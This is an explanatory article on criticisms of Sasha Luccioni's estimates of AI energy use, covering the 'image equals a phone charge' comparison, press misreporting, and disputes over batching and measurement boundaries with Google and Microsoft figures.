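# Criticisms of Sasha Luccioni's AI energy estimates and her replies

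## What Luccioni measured and who objects

Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist who measures how much energy artificial intelligence (AI) models use and how much carbon dioxide this produces. Her best-known study, posted in November 2023 with Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell, is the source of the widely repeated claim that making one AI image takes as much energy as charging a phone. Critics have since objected to her measurements and to other people's interpretations of them.

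In 2018 Luccioni was an AI researcher at the bank Morgan Stanley and felt, as she told NPR (2025), a "profound disconnect between my job and my values". She left in 2019 because she was unsure how to justify the technology's emissions and water use, according to Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*. In 2020 she helped create a tool that estimates the carbon footprint of running a piece of code. By 2024, TIME reported, developers had downloaded it more than a million times. In a 2022 study, she and her co-authors estimated the lifetime emissions of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at over 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

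According to WIRED's *What It Will Take to Make AI Sustainable*, Luccioni then spent four years at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. She was its AI and climate lead. In May 2026 she and Boris Gamazaychikov, the former head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal, with Gamazaychikov as chief executive and Luccioni as chief scientific officer. BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture* reports that they had already worked together on the AI Energy Score, which ranks open models by efficiency. In September 2026 the firm published a dashboard that estimates the relative energy use of the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The larger models on it used nearly four times as much energy on average as the smaller ones,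 according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026).

### Why people count energy per query

Training is the long computation that produces a model. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request, and a query (or prompt) is one such request together with its answer. One query uses far less energy than training, but a popular service answers an enormous number of them. In *Power Hungry Processing*, the published version of the 2023 study, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024) calculated how many queries it would take to use as much energy as training and later fine-tuning BLOOMz-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Training and fine-tuning took about 59,000 kilowatt-hours. At 0.0001 kilowatt-hours per query, about 593 million queries would use the same amount. A service that handled ten million queries a day would reach that number in about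 two months.

The energy used by a single query is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and a thousand make one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. The US Environmental Protection Agency currently puts one charge of an average smartphone at 22 Wh, up from 12 Wh before January 2024.

Researchers settled on energy per query partly because companies rarely publish energy or emissions data for their models. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025 in *Misinformation by Omission* and found that such direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. Outsiders who cannot see a company's total consumption can still run an open model on a rented chip, measure the energy it uses and divide by the number of answers. The result is also easy to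 compare with a household appliance's energy use, which helps explain its appeal to journalists.

The best-known estimate of ChatGPT's energy use, 3 Wh per question, goes back to a remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company. He told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a language model likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search. That October, an article by Alex de Vries put the energy use at about 3 Wh, ten times the 0.3 Wh that Google had given for a search in 2009. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that search engines now work quite differently. They checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 carried the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. BetaKit still repeated a version of the comparison in May 2026, in its report on the launch of Luccioni's own firm.

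Two estimates for the same kind of query can differ because they count different things. An estimate's measurement boundary is the list of what it counts, such as chips, ordinary processors, idle machines and cooling. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google engineers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues blame the lack of an agreed boundary for tenfold differences between published estimates for similar tasks.

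### The 2023 study

Most earlier work had dealt with training. Luccioni and colleagues compared how much energy many kinds of model use when run under the same conditions. They described their study as the first, to their knowledge, to deal only with inference.

Luccioni and her colleagues chose ten tasks involving text, images or both. For each task they took three of the most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face, 30 in all, such as film reviews for a model to label as positive or negative, or written descriptions for a model to turn into pictures. They then picked the eight most downloaded models for each task, leaving out a few that did not fit. To these 80 specialised models they added eight general-purpose models that can attempt many tasks on instruction, four from the Flan-T5 family and four from the BLOOMz family, for a total of 88. They tested the general-purpose models on only three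 of the tasks: text classification, question answering and summarisation.

Each model answered 1,000 queries from each dataset, and the researchers repeated every run ten times, so a specialised model, tested on three datasets, handled 30,000 queries. The researchers ran the queries one at a time, without batching (processing many users' queries together on one chip). They used a single Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, in a rented Amazon machine in Oregon that held eight of them. The results include the power drawn by the seven idle chips.

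The team logged energy use with Code Carbon, a software package Luccioni had helped write. It records the energy used by the AI chips, the main processor and the memory, but not the energy used to cool the building.

The averages below are in kilowatt-hours per 1,000 queries, which is the same as watt-hours per query.

| Task | What the model does | Mean (kWh per 1,000 queries) | Standard deviation |
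|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Labels a text, e.g. positive or negative | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Extractive question answering | Finds the answer in a given passage | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Masked language modelling | Fills in a missing word | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Token classification | Labels each word, e.g. as a name | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Image classification | Labels a picture | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Object detection | Locates things in a picture | 0.038 | 0.02 |
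| Text generation | Continues a text | 0.047 | 0.03 |
| Summarisation | Shortens a text | 0.049 | 0.01 |
| Image captioning | Describes a picture in words | 0.063 | 0.02 |
| Image generation | Makes a picture from words | 2.907 | 3.31 |

Making an image took about 60 times as much energy as generating text, and over 1,450 times as much as classifying it. The task explained more of the variation than the size of the model. An image generator with only 500 million parameters caused about 100 grams of carbon dioxide emissions per 1,000 queries, compared with around 0.6 grams for models that classify text.

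Two of these averages are easy to misread. For image generation, the standard deviation is larger than the mean because the eight models' energy use varied so widely, partly with the size of the images they make. Their median was 1.35 kWh, less than half the mean. For text generation, the models added only ten tokens (words or parts of words) to each input. Elsworth and colleagues note that the French company Mistral treats 400 tokens as a typical answer from its chatbot. The 0.047 Wh figure is therefore the energy used to generate a phrase and shouldn't be taken as the energy used for a chatbot's reply.

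### The finding its authors stressed

Luccioni and colleagues called the gap between general-purpose and specialised models on the same well-defined task "the most compelling takeaway of our study", though it was the image result that became famous. They reported the gap mostly in grams of carbon dioxide, which rise and fall with energy use here because every test drew on the same regional grid.

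On text classification, a small specialised model caused 0.32 grams of emissions per 1,000 queries. Flan-T5-XL caused 2.66 grams and BLOOMz-7B 4.67 grams, roughly eight and fifteen times as much. On question answering, the general-purpose models caused more than three times the emissions of a specialised one in one comparison and about thirty times in another, which used science questions. The gap was narrower for summaries, with 20 to 30 grams for general-purpose models and 4 to 10 for specialised ones. This gap seems to come mostly from size, since none of the specialised summarisers had more than 600 million parameters and the largest general-purpose model had 11 billion.

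This is because a specialised classifier chooses between two categories, while a general-purpose model has to generate the word "positive" or "negative" by scoring its entire vocabulary.

The lower-emission model was not always as accurate. The 0.32-gram classifier labelled 75% of the sentences correctly on one set of film reviews, compared with 96% and 94% for the two general-purpose models. Another small classifier, tuned on that set, reached 99%. On the science questions, the specialised models scored between 44% and 48% and the BLOOMz models above 90%, but on a standard reading test the BLOOMz models did far worse than the specialised ones. Luccioni and her co-authors warn that a single metric suits the two kinds of model badly. They accept that general-purpose models are useful because they can do many tasks, but see no convincing evidence that tasks such as web search or navigation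 need them.

Luccioni still makes similar arguments. In May 2026 she gave the example of a brand that wants to gauge buyers' feelings from the comments on its website. "You don't need to use a frontier LLM for that," she told Hemmadi (2026) in *This leading researcher wants to make the AI boom more sustainable*, referring to the most advanced large language models of the time.

All 88 models that Luccioni and colleagues measured were open models that anyone could download in 2023, and several were already old. The text generators included three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the largest of them had 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The study could not include ChatGPT because OpenAI does not let outsiders run it on their own machines. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that their study did not represent every way of deploying a model and offered it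 as a first set of data points.

### Who objects

The simplest objection concerns the comparison between generating an image and charging a phone. Readers who checked it against the study say it misstates the results, because Luccioni and her co-authors applied it only to the least efficient of their image models.

Engineers at Google and Microsoft object instead to the test conditions. A company running a model in production, for real customers at scale, can batch queries and so use less energy on each. At Google, Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant. They wrote that the AI Energy Score's method of handling one query at a time is "likely not representative of a production inference environment". They also compare their work with Luccioni's BLOOM study, but not with *Power Hungry Processing*. At Microsoft, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues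 (2025) criticized public estimates in general. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, they estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query for very large models and concluded that widely cited figures are 4 to 20 times too high.

The remaining objection is that one person's chatbot use is too small to matter. Writers such as Andy Masley, an essayist, and Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at Our World in Data, make this argument. They object to how people use such measurements, above all to make individuals feel that they should give up chatbots for the sake of the climate, but they mostly do not dispute the measurements themselves.

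## Does one AI image use as much energy as charging a phone?

Luccioni and colleagues tested eight image generators. Based on the official 2023 figure for the energy needed to charge a phone, one generator used nearly a full charge per image, and the other seven used far less. The press reported this one result as if it applied to AI images in general. Based on the current figure, the highest result is about half a charge.

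### Where the comparison came from

In their November 2023 preprint, Luccioni and colleagues used phone charges to give a sense of scale, taking the official figure at the time of 12 Wh per charge. The most efficient text generator used 16% of a charge to answer 1,000 queries. The least efficient image generator used 11.49 kWh to make 1,000 images, about 950 charges, or "nearly 1 charge per image generation". They added in the same sentence that image models varied widely.

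Luccioni and her coauthors did not name the model behind the 11.49 kWh, but it was almost certainly Stability AI's open model Stable Diffusion XL. They identified it as the most carbon-intensive image generator, and they ran every test on the same grid, so it would also have used the most energy.

On 1 December 2023, MIT Technology Review published an article by Melissa Heikkilä about the preprint, headlined "Making an image with generative AI uses as much energy as charging your phone". Raicu later used the headline to open *The Environmental Impact of Generating Images with AI*, an ethics case study for Santa Clara University. Heikkilä's opening lines were slightly narrower, since she attributed the figure to "a powerful AI model" (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Regenerative AI's energy gobbling needs may pose a climate change problem*, 2024). A reader would still take this to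 mean powerful models in general, but the figure was for a single model.

After the official figure for a phone charge rose to 22 Wh, Luccioni and colleagues changed "nearly 1 charge" to "around half a charge" in the published version of the paper and explained why in a footnote. Their energy measurement stayed the same. The table below compares their image results with the old and new charging figures.

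| Result for image generation | Energy per image | Share of a 12 Wh charge | Share of a 22 Wh charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least efficient model | 11.49 Wh | 96% | 52% |
| Mean of the eight models | 2.907 Wh | 24% | 13% |
| Median of the eight models | 1.35 Wh | 11% | 6% |

The least efficient model also raises the mean. The other seven average about 1.7 Wh per image, or 8% of a phone charge at the current figure. Each model made 30,000 images in the tests, so at 11.49 Wh per image the least efficient one would have used about 345 kWh, compared with 755 kWh for the whole study of 88 models.

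Journalists in 2023 could have reported a typical value of between a tenth and a quarter of a phone charge per image. At least one did, according to highlights from a press article that a reader, ufuksfk, posted that December. The highlights included the mean of 2.907 kWh per 1,000 images, or 24% of a charge per image.

### How the press repeated it

Most coverage dropped the qualification. Engadget's *Researchers quantify the carbon footprint of generating AI images* likened creating any photograph with AI to charging a phone, and Hypebeast's *Researchers Conduct Study on the Carbon Footprint of AI* (2023) repeated the comparison, crediting Engadget. Engadget also gave the figure for text as 16% of a charge without saying that it covers 1,000 queries.

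The same omission distorted another of the study's comparisons even more. Luccioni and colleagues calculated that making 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion XL emits about as much carbon dioxide as driving 4.1 miles in an average petrol car. MIT Technology Review reported this correctly, in a sentence that Axbom (2023) quoted a few days later. But a short item in The Verge, reproduced in TechYes' *How many phone charges does an AI-generated image take?*, equated one image from the least efficient model with about four miles of driving, when the correct distance is 6.6 metres.

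The Verge also said that generating one image takes about as much energy as charging a phone, but the two claims cannot both be true. The 4.1 miles correspond to the 11.49 kWh that Stable Diffusion XL used to generate 1,000 images, or about 950 phone charges.

Gizmodo's *Generating AI Images Uses as Much Energy as Charging Your Phone* also omitted that the comparison to driving four miles was for 1,000 images, and applied it to two commercial products, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E. Further down, Gizmodo noted that the study had tested neither. Geek Native's *Generating AI images uses the same amount of energy* then repeated the claim about the two products.

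Even the correct version of the driving comparison may understate emissions by a factor of two. Luccioni and colleagues give the average for the Oregon grid as 297.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. But they report that generating 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion XL used 11.49 kWh and emitted 1,594 grams, which is only 139 grams per kWh. Their figures for general-purpose models give the same lower ratio. At the stated grid average, 1,000 images would emit about 3,400 grams, as much as driving nearly nine miles.

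Comparing the best text model with the worst image model also exaggerated the gap between text and images. In May 2024 *AI is an energy hog*, an MIT Technology Review newsletter, said that creating images takes thousands of times more energy than generating text. That is right for those two models, which differ by a factor of about 6,000, but the averages for text and images differ by a factor of about 60. The newsletter was otherwise more careful than most of the coverage. It limited the phone comparison to "some powerful AI models" and made clear that the driving comparison was for 1,000 images.

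In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni and colleagues traced three popular claims about AI and the climate to their origins. The phone comparison was not one of them, but one of the three had a similar history. In 2019 Strubell, a co-author of both papers, had estimated that one unusually large training procedure produced as many emissions as five cars over their lifetimes. News outlets picked up the number, and people came to treat it as the footprint of training any AI model.

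### Why the top figure was so high

Part of the 11.49 Wh comes from the test conditions. The test did not batch requests, so each request's total included all the energy the chip used, even when the chip was not fully busy. The total also included energy used by the machine's seven idle chips, which draw power throughout a run, so this overhead is larger for slower models.

Image generators also vary widely in how much computing they do per picture. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, running the network again each time. Chung, Wu and colleagues at the University of Michigan found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) that the number of steps and the size of the picture affect energy use at least as much as the size of the model. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and takes 50 steps, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion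 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion parameters but takes only 28 steps.

In 2025, Luccioni and colleagues listed Stable Diffusion XL at about 1.64 Wh per image, using results from the AI Energy Score. This is a seventh of the 2023 figure and about 7% of a phone charge.

The later figure counts only the energy of the AI chip, while the earlier one also includes the main processor, the memory and the idle chips. The hardware also changed, from an A100 in the 2023 tests to its successor, the H100, in the AI Energy Score, according to Bahi (2026) in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates of AI energy use. The sevenfold difference therefore does not show that the model became seven times more efficient, or that the first measurement was seven times too high. Batching explains none of the difference, because the AI Energy Score also handles one request at a time, as Chung and colleagues point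 out.

By a rough conversion, differences in what was measured explain only part of the gap between the same model's two results. To make estimates comparable, Bahi multiplies chip-only figures by 1.72, a ratio derived from Google's measurements of its own service, to account for the rest of the server and the building's cooling and other overheads. This would raise the 1.64 Wh to about 2.8 Wh. Bahi multiplies figures that already include the server by 1.13 to cover the building, which would raise the 11.49 Wh to about 13 Wh. The two results would still differ by a factor of more than four.

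The idle chips, the newer hardware and changes in software or settings could all have contributed to the remaining difference. The newer hardware may not account for much of it, because Chung and colleagues found a median energy saving of only 15% for image generation when they compared the H100 with the next generation, the B200. Luccioni and colleagues published logs that list energy use separately for AI chips, processor and memory, so outsiders could work out at least part of the answer.

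### Newer measurements

The most detailed study of image generators since then is *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025), by Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues at the University of Florence. They tested 17 open models on one workstation with a single high-end consumer graphics card. Like Luccioni's team, they measured energy use with Code Carbon, but their workstation had no idle AI chips to add to the total.

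Across 9,180 runs, the models' median energy use per image ranged from 0.086 Wh for LCM-SSD-1B, a smaller version of Stable Diffusion XL, to 4.08 Wh for Lumina, which the paper reports as a 46-fold difference. Even Lumina's median was less than a fifth of the current figure for charging a phone.

The effect of image size on energy use varied widely between models. When Bertazzini and colleagues doubled the height and width from 512 to 1,024 pixels, Lumina's energy use rose almost fivefold, while that of the PixArt family hardly changed. Prompt length made no significant difference. Better images did not require more energy. Flash SD3 scored best on a standard measure of image quality and used little energy, whereas Lumina used the most energy and scored worst, largely because it makes poor images at the smallest size.

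MIT Technology Review, which had made the phone comparison famous, published much lower numbers in May 2025. Its reporters James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart reported 0.63 to 1.22 Wh per image, or 3% to 6% of a phone charge. The lower figure is for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes it on his blog as 2,282 joules. According to Bahi, the reporters' figures are measured chip energy, doubled to allow for the rest of the system.

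| Model | Source | Energy per image | Share of a 22 Wh charge | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Luccioni and colleagues, 2023 tests | 11.49 Wh | 52% | AI chip, seven idle chips, processor, memory |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Luccioni and colleagues, 2025 table | 1.64 Wh | 7% | AI chip only |
| Mitsua Diffusion One | Luccioni and colleagues, 2025 table | 0.19 Wh | 1% | AI chip only |
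| Lumina | Bertazzini and colleagues | 4.08 Wh | 19% | Graphics chip, processor, memory |
| LCM-SSD-1B | Bertazzini and colleagues | 0.086 Wh | 0.4% | Graphics chip, processor, memory |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | O'Donnell and Crownhart | 0.63 Wh | 3% | AI chip, doubled |

Two papers from 2026 do not change this much. Chung and colleagues ran recent image models with batching, on current chips and with software that companies use to serve customers, and still found a 20-fold difference between the models. Bahi's central estimate is 1.2 Wh per image, with a range from 0.63 to 13 Wh. The upper end appears to be the 2023 worst case plus the 13% Bahi adds for the building. The central estimate rests on little evidence, since the database holds only four estimates for images, from two sources, and does not include the Florence measurements.

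The energy gap between images and text has closed for the largest text models. In the 2025 table from Luccioni and colleagues, three text generators used more chip energy per query than Stable Diffusion XL used per image. Cohere's Command-R Plus used the most, at 3.4 Wh. The 2023 study found a 60-fold gap, but it measured small text models producing very short outputs, so that figure is a poor guide to the energy a large model uses for a long answer.

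All of these measurements are of open models. Bertazzini and colleagues had to leave out DALL-E and Midjourney, the products that Gizmodo named, because those run only on their owners' machines.

### Is a phone charge a lot of energy?

Some critics object to the comparison itself as well as the number. They argue that charging a phone takes very little energy, so the comparison makes a small amount sound alarming. At 22 Wh per charge, fully charging a phone every day for a year uses about 8 kWh. That would cost $1.35 at 16.8 cents per kWh, the average US household price that Bahi uses. The energy for one charge would light a 10-watt LED bulb for a little over two hours.

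Kirschner posted the MIT Technology Review headline on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether the forum should still recommend AI-generated preview images for posts. Another user replied that a phone charge causes about 20 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, less than a person breathes out in an hour, and saw no reason to remove the feature. The user assumed a very dirty grid that emits one kilogram of carbon dioxide per kWh. The same charge would cause about 6 grams of emissions at the Oregon grid's stated average.

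Estimates of the energy in a phone charge also vary. TechRadar's *5 power-hungry appliances that use less energy than generating an image* puts a full charge at 8.4 Wh, about as much energy as generating seven ChatGPT images. At the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of 22 Wh, a charge would equal about 18 of those images.

The argument that such small amounts matter depends on volume. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that emissions "can add up quickly" once millions of people use image generators. By Bahi's formula, if a billion people each made one image a day at 1.2 Wh, the average power draw would be about 50 megawatts, less than 0.1% of what all data centres are projected to use in 2026. In the worst case, at 11.49 Wh per image, it would be about 480 megawatts, which is the output of a sizeable power station but only 0.7% of that projected use.

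Doug Belshaw, who co-wrote a paper on AI for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, used the phone comparison in a reply to Masley. Masley had assumed that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh and written that image generators seem to use the same amount, "with large error bars". In *Oh I'm using more energy*, Belshaw answered "Um, no" and wrote that an image uses about as much energy as one phone charge. That figure is the worst case in the study behind the comparison. The study's mean was 2.9 Wh per image, almost exactly Masley's figure, and its median was less than half of his figure.

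Even if the correction had been right, it would have done little for Belshaw's case. Masley priced 3 Wh at $0.00051 in Washington, DC, and at that rate 11.49 Wh costs about a fifth of a cent. Belshaw's stronger arguments do not depend on the phone comparison. He objected that companies are building AI into so many products that people are almost forced to use it, and he wanted governments to regulate those companies instead of blaming users.

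## Do her tests represent commercial chatbots?

Engineers at Google and Microsoft argue that because Luccioni tests models one query at a time instead of in batches, her results should be higher than a commercial chatbot's actual energy use. They are right about the largest language models she has tested, but not about the text figure in her 2023 study, which is a fifth of Google's own figure for Gemini.

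### How batching saves energy

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. With a single user, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. If it handles queries from 20 users together, one pass through the parameters yields 20 tokens, one for each user.

Suppose a machine draws 1,000 watts and takes nine seconds to answer a single query, which uses 2.5 Wh. If it handles 20 queries at once, it might draw 1,500 watts and take 12 seconds. The batch then uses 5 Wh, or 0.25 Wh per query, a tenth of the original figure, though each user waits three seconds longer.

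Those numbers are only an illustration. In real tests, Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five but slowed responses. The saving levels off once the chip is fully used. Long answers also take up more of the chip's memory, so it can handle fewer queries at once. On one chip, the model Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 ordinary conversations at once, but only 128 when reasoning through problems. It used 23 times as much energy per answer on the problems, mainly because those answers were 11 times as long.

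Luccioni has studied batching herself, as a co-author of *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025), which tested batches of 1 to 1,024 queries. Efficient serving software and related techniques cut total energy use by up to 73% compared with an unoptimised setup, in a simulation where the software could group queries freely. A live service cannot always do that. The team also warned that estimates based on a chip's theoretical performance are well below its real energy use.

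### The BLOOM measurement

Luccioni's highest figure for a chatbot-like service comes from her work on BLOOM. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (2023), she, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat ran the model for about 18 days on a rented Google machine with 16 A100 chips. It answered 230,768 requests, one at a time, and used 914 kWh, or 3.96 Wh per request. Elsworth and colleagues round this to 4 Wh in their review of earlier measurements and note that the requests were not batched.

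Low traffic also raised the energy per request. The machine received 558 requests an hour on average, and it used about 0.28 kWh every ten minutes even during periods with almost no requests. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat calculated that keeping the model in memory used about three-quarters of the energy. That leaves about 1 Wh per request for the answers themselves. If twice as many requests had come in and the machine had kept up, the total would have fallen to about 2.5 Wh per request, even without batching.

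ChatGPT gets far more traffic than BLOOM did in Luccioni's test. Epoch AI, an AI research group, cites a figure of one billion messages a day in early 2025, or about 11,600 a second. It discounts the BLOOM result because the test had low traffic and did not batch requests.

Luccioni and her co-authors had already made much the same point. They wrote that their setup was "not necessarily representative of all deployment use cases", and they planned to study what happens when enough queries arrive to fill every batch.

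Google's figures make 4 Wh look less extreme for its time. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy use for the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, when it reached 0.24 Wh. This implies nearly 8 Wh in May 2024, twice the BLOOM figure. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and only a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. Part of the drop may come from how they define the median. They rank Gemini's models by average energy per prompt and take the average for whichever model serves the middle prompt, so the figure can fall sharply when a smaller model starts serving that prompt.

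### One model, five results

The objection to the AI Energy Score is easiest to check on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Elsworth and colleagues found that one method gave about 580 prompts per kWh (1.72 Wh per prompt) and another about 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt). The 1.72 Wh figure is from the AI Energy Score. The 0.28 Wh figure appears to be from ML.ENERGY, a benchmark by Chung's group that batches queries.

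Oviedo and colleagues' estimate for the same model was even lower, at 0.09 Wh. They adjusted the AI Energy Score's result to 1.01 Wh because they assume that commercial services use 8 bits per parameter instead of 16.

| Source | Energy per query, Llama 3.1 70B | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | 1.72 Wh | One query at a time, chips only |
| AI Energy Score, adjusted by Oviedo and colleagues | 1.01 Wh | As above, converted to 8-bit format |
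| Lower result in Elsworth and colleagues | 0.28 Wh | Batched |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.09 Wh | Simulated, fully busy machine, whole server and building |
| ML.ENERGY, later version | 0.04 Wh | Batched, chips only |

The Microsoft estimate is a simulation, not a measurement of Microsoft's services. Oviedo and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, multiply a server's power by the number of tokens in an answer, divide by the number of tokens the server produces each second for all its users, and add the building's overhead. They took the server speeds from Nvidia benchmarks of fully loaded machines. Real services have quiet hours and spare machines. The team adds 31% for these and for networking to its total for a large service, but not to its figures per query.

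Batching may not explain the whole gap for this model. In Luccioni and colleagues' 2025 table, Llama 3 70B used 60 times as much chip energy as phi-4, a Microsoft model with a fifth as many parameters. The AI Energy Score runs both one query at a time. It has to spread the larger model over several chips, but Fernandez and colleagues found that using four chips instead of one raised energy use by only 55% for single queries. Something else in the setup, or longer answers from the larger models, probably raised the measured energy use.

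For small models, the two kinds of test roughly agree. Luccioni's table lists 0.019 Wh of chip energy for Google's Gemma 7B. MIT Technology Review's reporters gave 57 joules, or 0.016 Wh, for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B, using ML.ENERGY's batched tests. The figures may agree only because the tests used answers of different lengths. The settings Hugging Face published for one AI Energy Score run, on another eight-billion-parameter model, limit each answer to exactly ten tokens. If the leaderboard used the same limit, its short answers would have offset the lack of batching.

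### What her figures leave out

In Luccioni's 2023 tests, generating text used an average of 0.047 Wh, but for only ten tokens. Oviedo and colleagues assume a median of 300 tokens for an ordinary chatbot reply. Fernandez and colleagues found that the energy for generating text rises in proportion to its length, so a 300-token reply would have used up to 1.4 Wh in the 2023 tests. That is nearly six times Google's median, even though the models Luccioni tested were probably much smaller. The engineers' objection therefore does apply to the 2023 tests when the results are scaled to the length of a chatbot's reply.

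The AI Energy Score also leaves out some energy, because it ranks models only by the energy their AI chips use. Its documentation recommends estimating the total by adding the energy used by the processor, memory, networking and storage, then multiplying by the building's overhead. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the documentation suggests adding 30% for the processor and memory, and then 20% for the building. This would raise the 1.72 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B to about 2.7 Wh.

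Google's measurements give an idea of how much a narrow boundary can hide. Elsworth and colleagues first imitated a typical benchmark by counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of their data centres, and got 0.10 Wh per prompt. They then measured the whole service:

| What Google counted | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips, all data centres | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
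| Idle spare machines | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh |

Including less efficient data centres raises the figure from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, and the wider boundary accounts for the rest of the increase, to 0.24 Wh.

The total covers only text prompts and excludes training, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. Google did not publish the length of the prompts or answers. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts use far more energy and would pull up the mean. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would therefore underestimate the service's total consumption.

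Long answers are the main reason to be careful with the low commercial figures. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query but 3.91 Wh per query when the median answer is 5,000 tokens, as is common when a model reasons at length. The higher estimate is about what BLOOM used per request, even though it assumes batching and newer chips.

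### Why she tested without batching

Luccioni and her colleagues explained this choice when describing their methods in the 2023 study, not in reply to Google or Microsoft. They wrote that they ran queries one after another to reflect how much real deployments vary, which can make batching difficult. That fairly describes a company or university that hosts its own model for a few hundred users, but not ChatGPT, where thousands of queries arrive every second and the software can add a new one to a batch as soon as another finishes.

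The AI Energy Score uses a batch size of one for every model so that differences in batching do not affect the ranking, although its documentation acknowledges that large systems use larger batches. The project is meant to award one to five stars for relative efficiency, and a ranking can be right even if all the underlying numbers are too high.

Batching helps some models more than others. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models. The 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16 queries, but less or the same in all twelve with batches of 65 to 256. A test that runs one query at a time could therefore give the better rating to the version that uses more energy in a busy data centre.

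Larger differences seem to remain when requests are batched. In December 2025 the AI Energy Score team tested 40 open models and found that they used 30 times as much energy on average with reasoning as without it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Chung and colleagues, who did use batching, found that problem-solving with reasoning took 25 times as much energy as ordinary conversation.

### Can outsiders estimate what closed models use?

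The AI Energy Score lets companies test closed models on their own machines and submit the results without revealing the model, but Luccioni told MIT Technology Review in May 2025 that few had done so. She wanted people to "stop trying to reverse-engineer numbers based on hearsay" and to press the companies for real numbers.

In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley responded to the magazine's statement that "we have little to go on at all" and to Gamazaychikov's description of the closed providers as a black box. He argued that outsiders know more than they suggest. Masley quoted Luccioni's remark further down but did not answer it.

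He started from an estimate that Microsoft and OpenAI owned at most the equivalent of 800,000 H100 chips, each drawing 700 watts at full capacity. If all of them answered ChatGPT queries around the clock, they would use 13.44 million kWh a day. Dividing that by a billion queries gives a maximum average of 13.4 Wh per query.

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the power used by the rest of the server and the data centre. Epoch AI puts the total with these included at up to about 1,500 watts per H100, which raises the maximum to 28.8 Wh, slightly more than double. Such calculations give only an upper limit on energy use, as Michigan Engineering (2026) points out, and this one also depends on an outside estimate of how many chips the companies own.

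Masley is right that public information sets a limit, but the limit is too loose to settle the dispute over batching because it is compatible with 0.3 Wh, 3 Wh and the BLOOM figure. It also applies only to the average. Epoch AI estimates that a query with 100,000 tokens of input, roughly 200 pages, could use almost 40 Wh.

Epoch AI's own estimate for ChatGPT, from February 2025, is more informative but relies on more guesses. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 500 tokens per answer. Each token takes about two calculations per parameter, so the whole answer takes about 100 trillion. An H100 at full speed would need a tenth of a second, but Epoch AI assumes that the chip reaches only 10% of that speed, so the answer takes one second of chip time. At 70% of 1,500 watts, this comes to about 0.3 Wh.

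OpenAI has not confirmed the size of the model, and the 10% is partly a guess based on the prices other companies charge to run open models. Epoch AI accepts that different assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that an average query uses about 0.34 Wh. This is very close to Epoch AI's estimate, but Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman did not explain what the number includes or how OpenAI calculated it. The match therefore gives Epoch AI's method only weak support.

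### The case for disclosure

Luccioni made her fullest argument against guesswork in *Misinformation by Omission*, posted in the same month as Altman's figure. She and her colleagues argue that when companies publish nothing, people rely on rough estimates and drop the caveats as they repeat them. Their main example is the 3 Wh figure for a ChatGPT query, which they trace to the remark by Google's chairman about the cost of a search.

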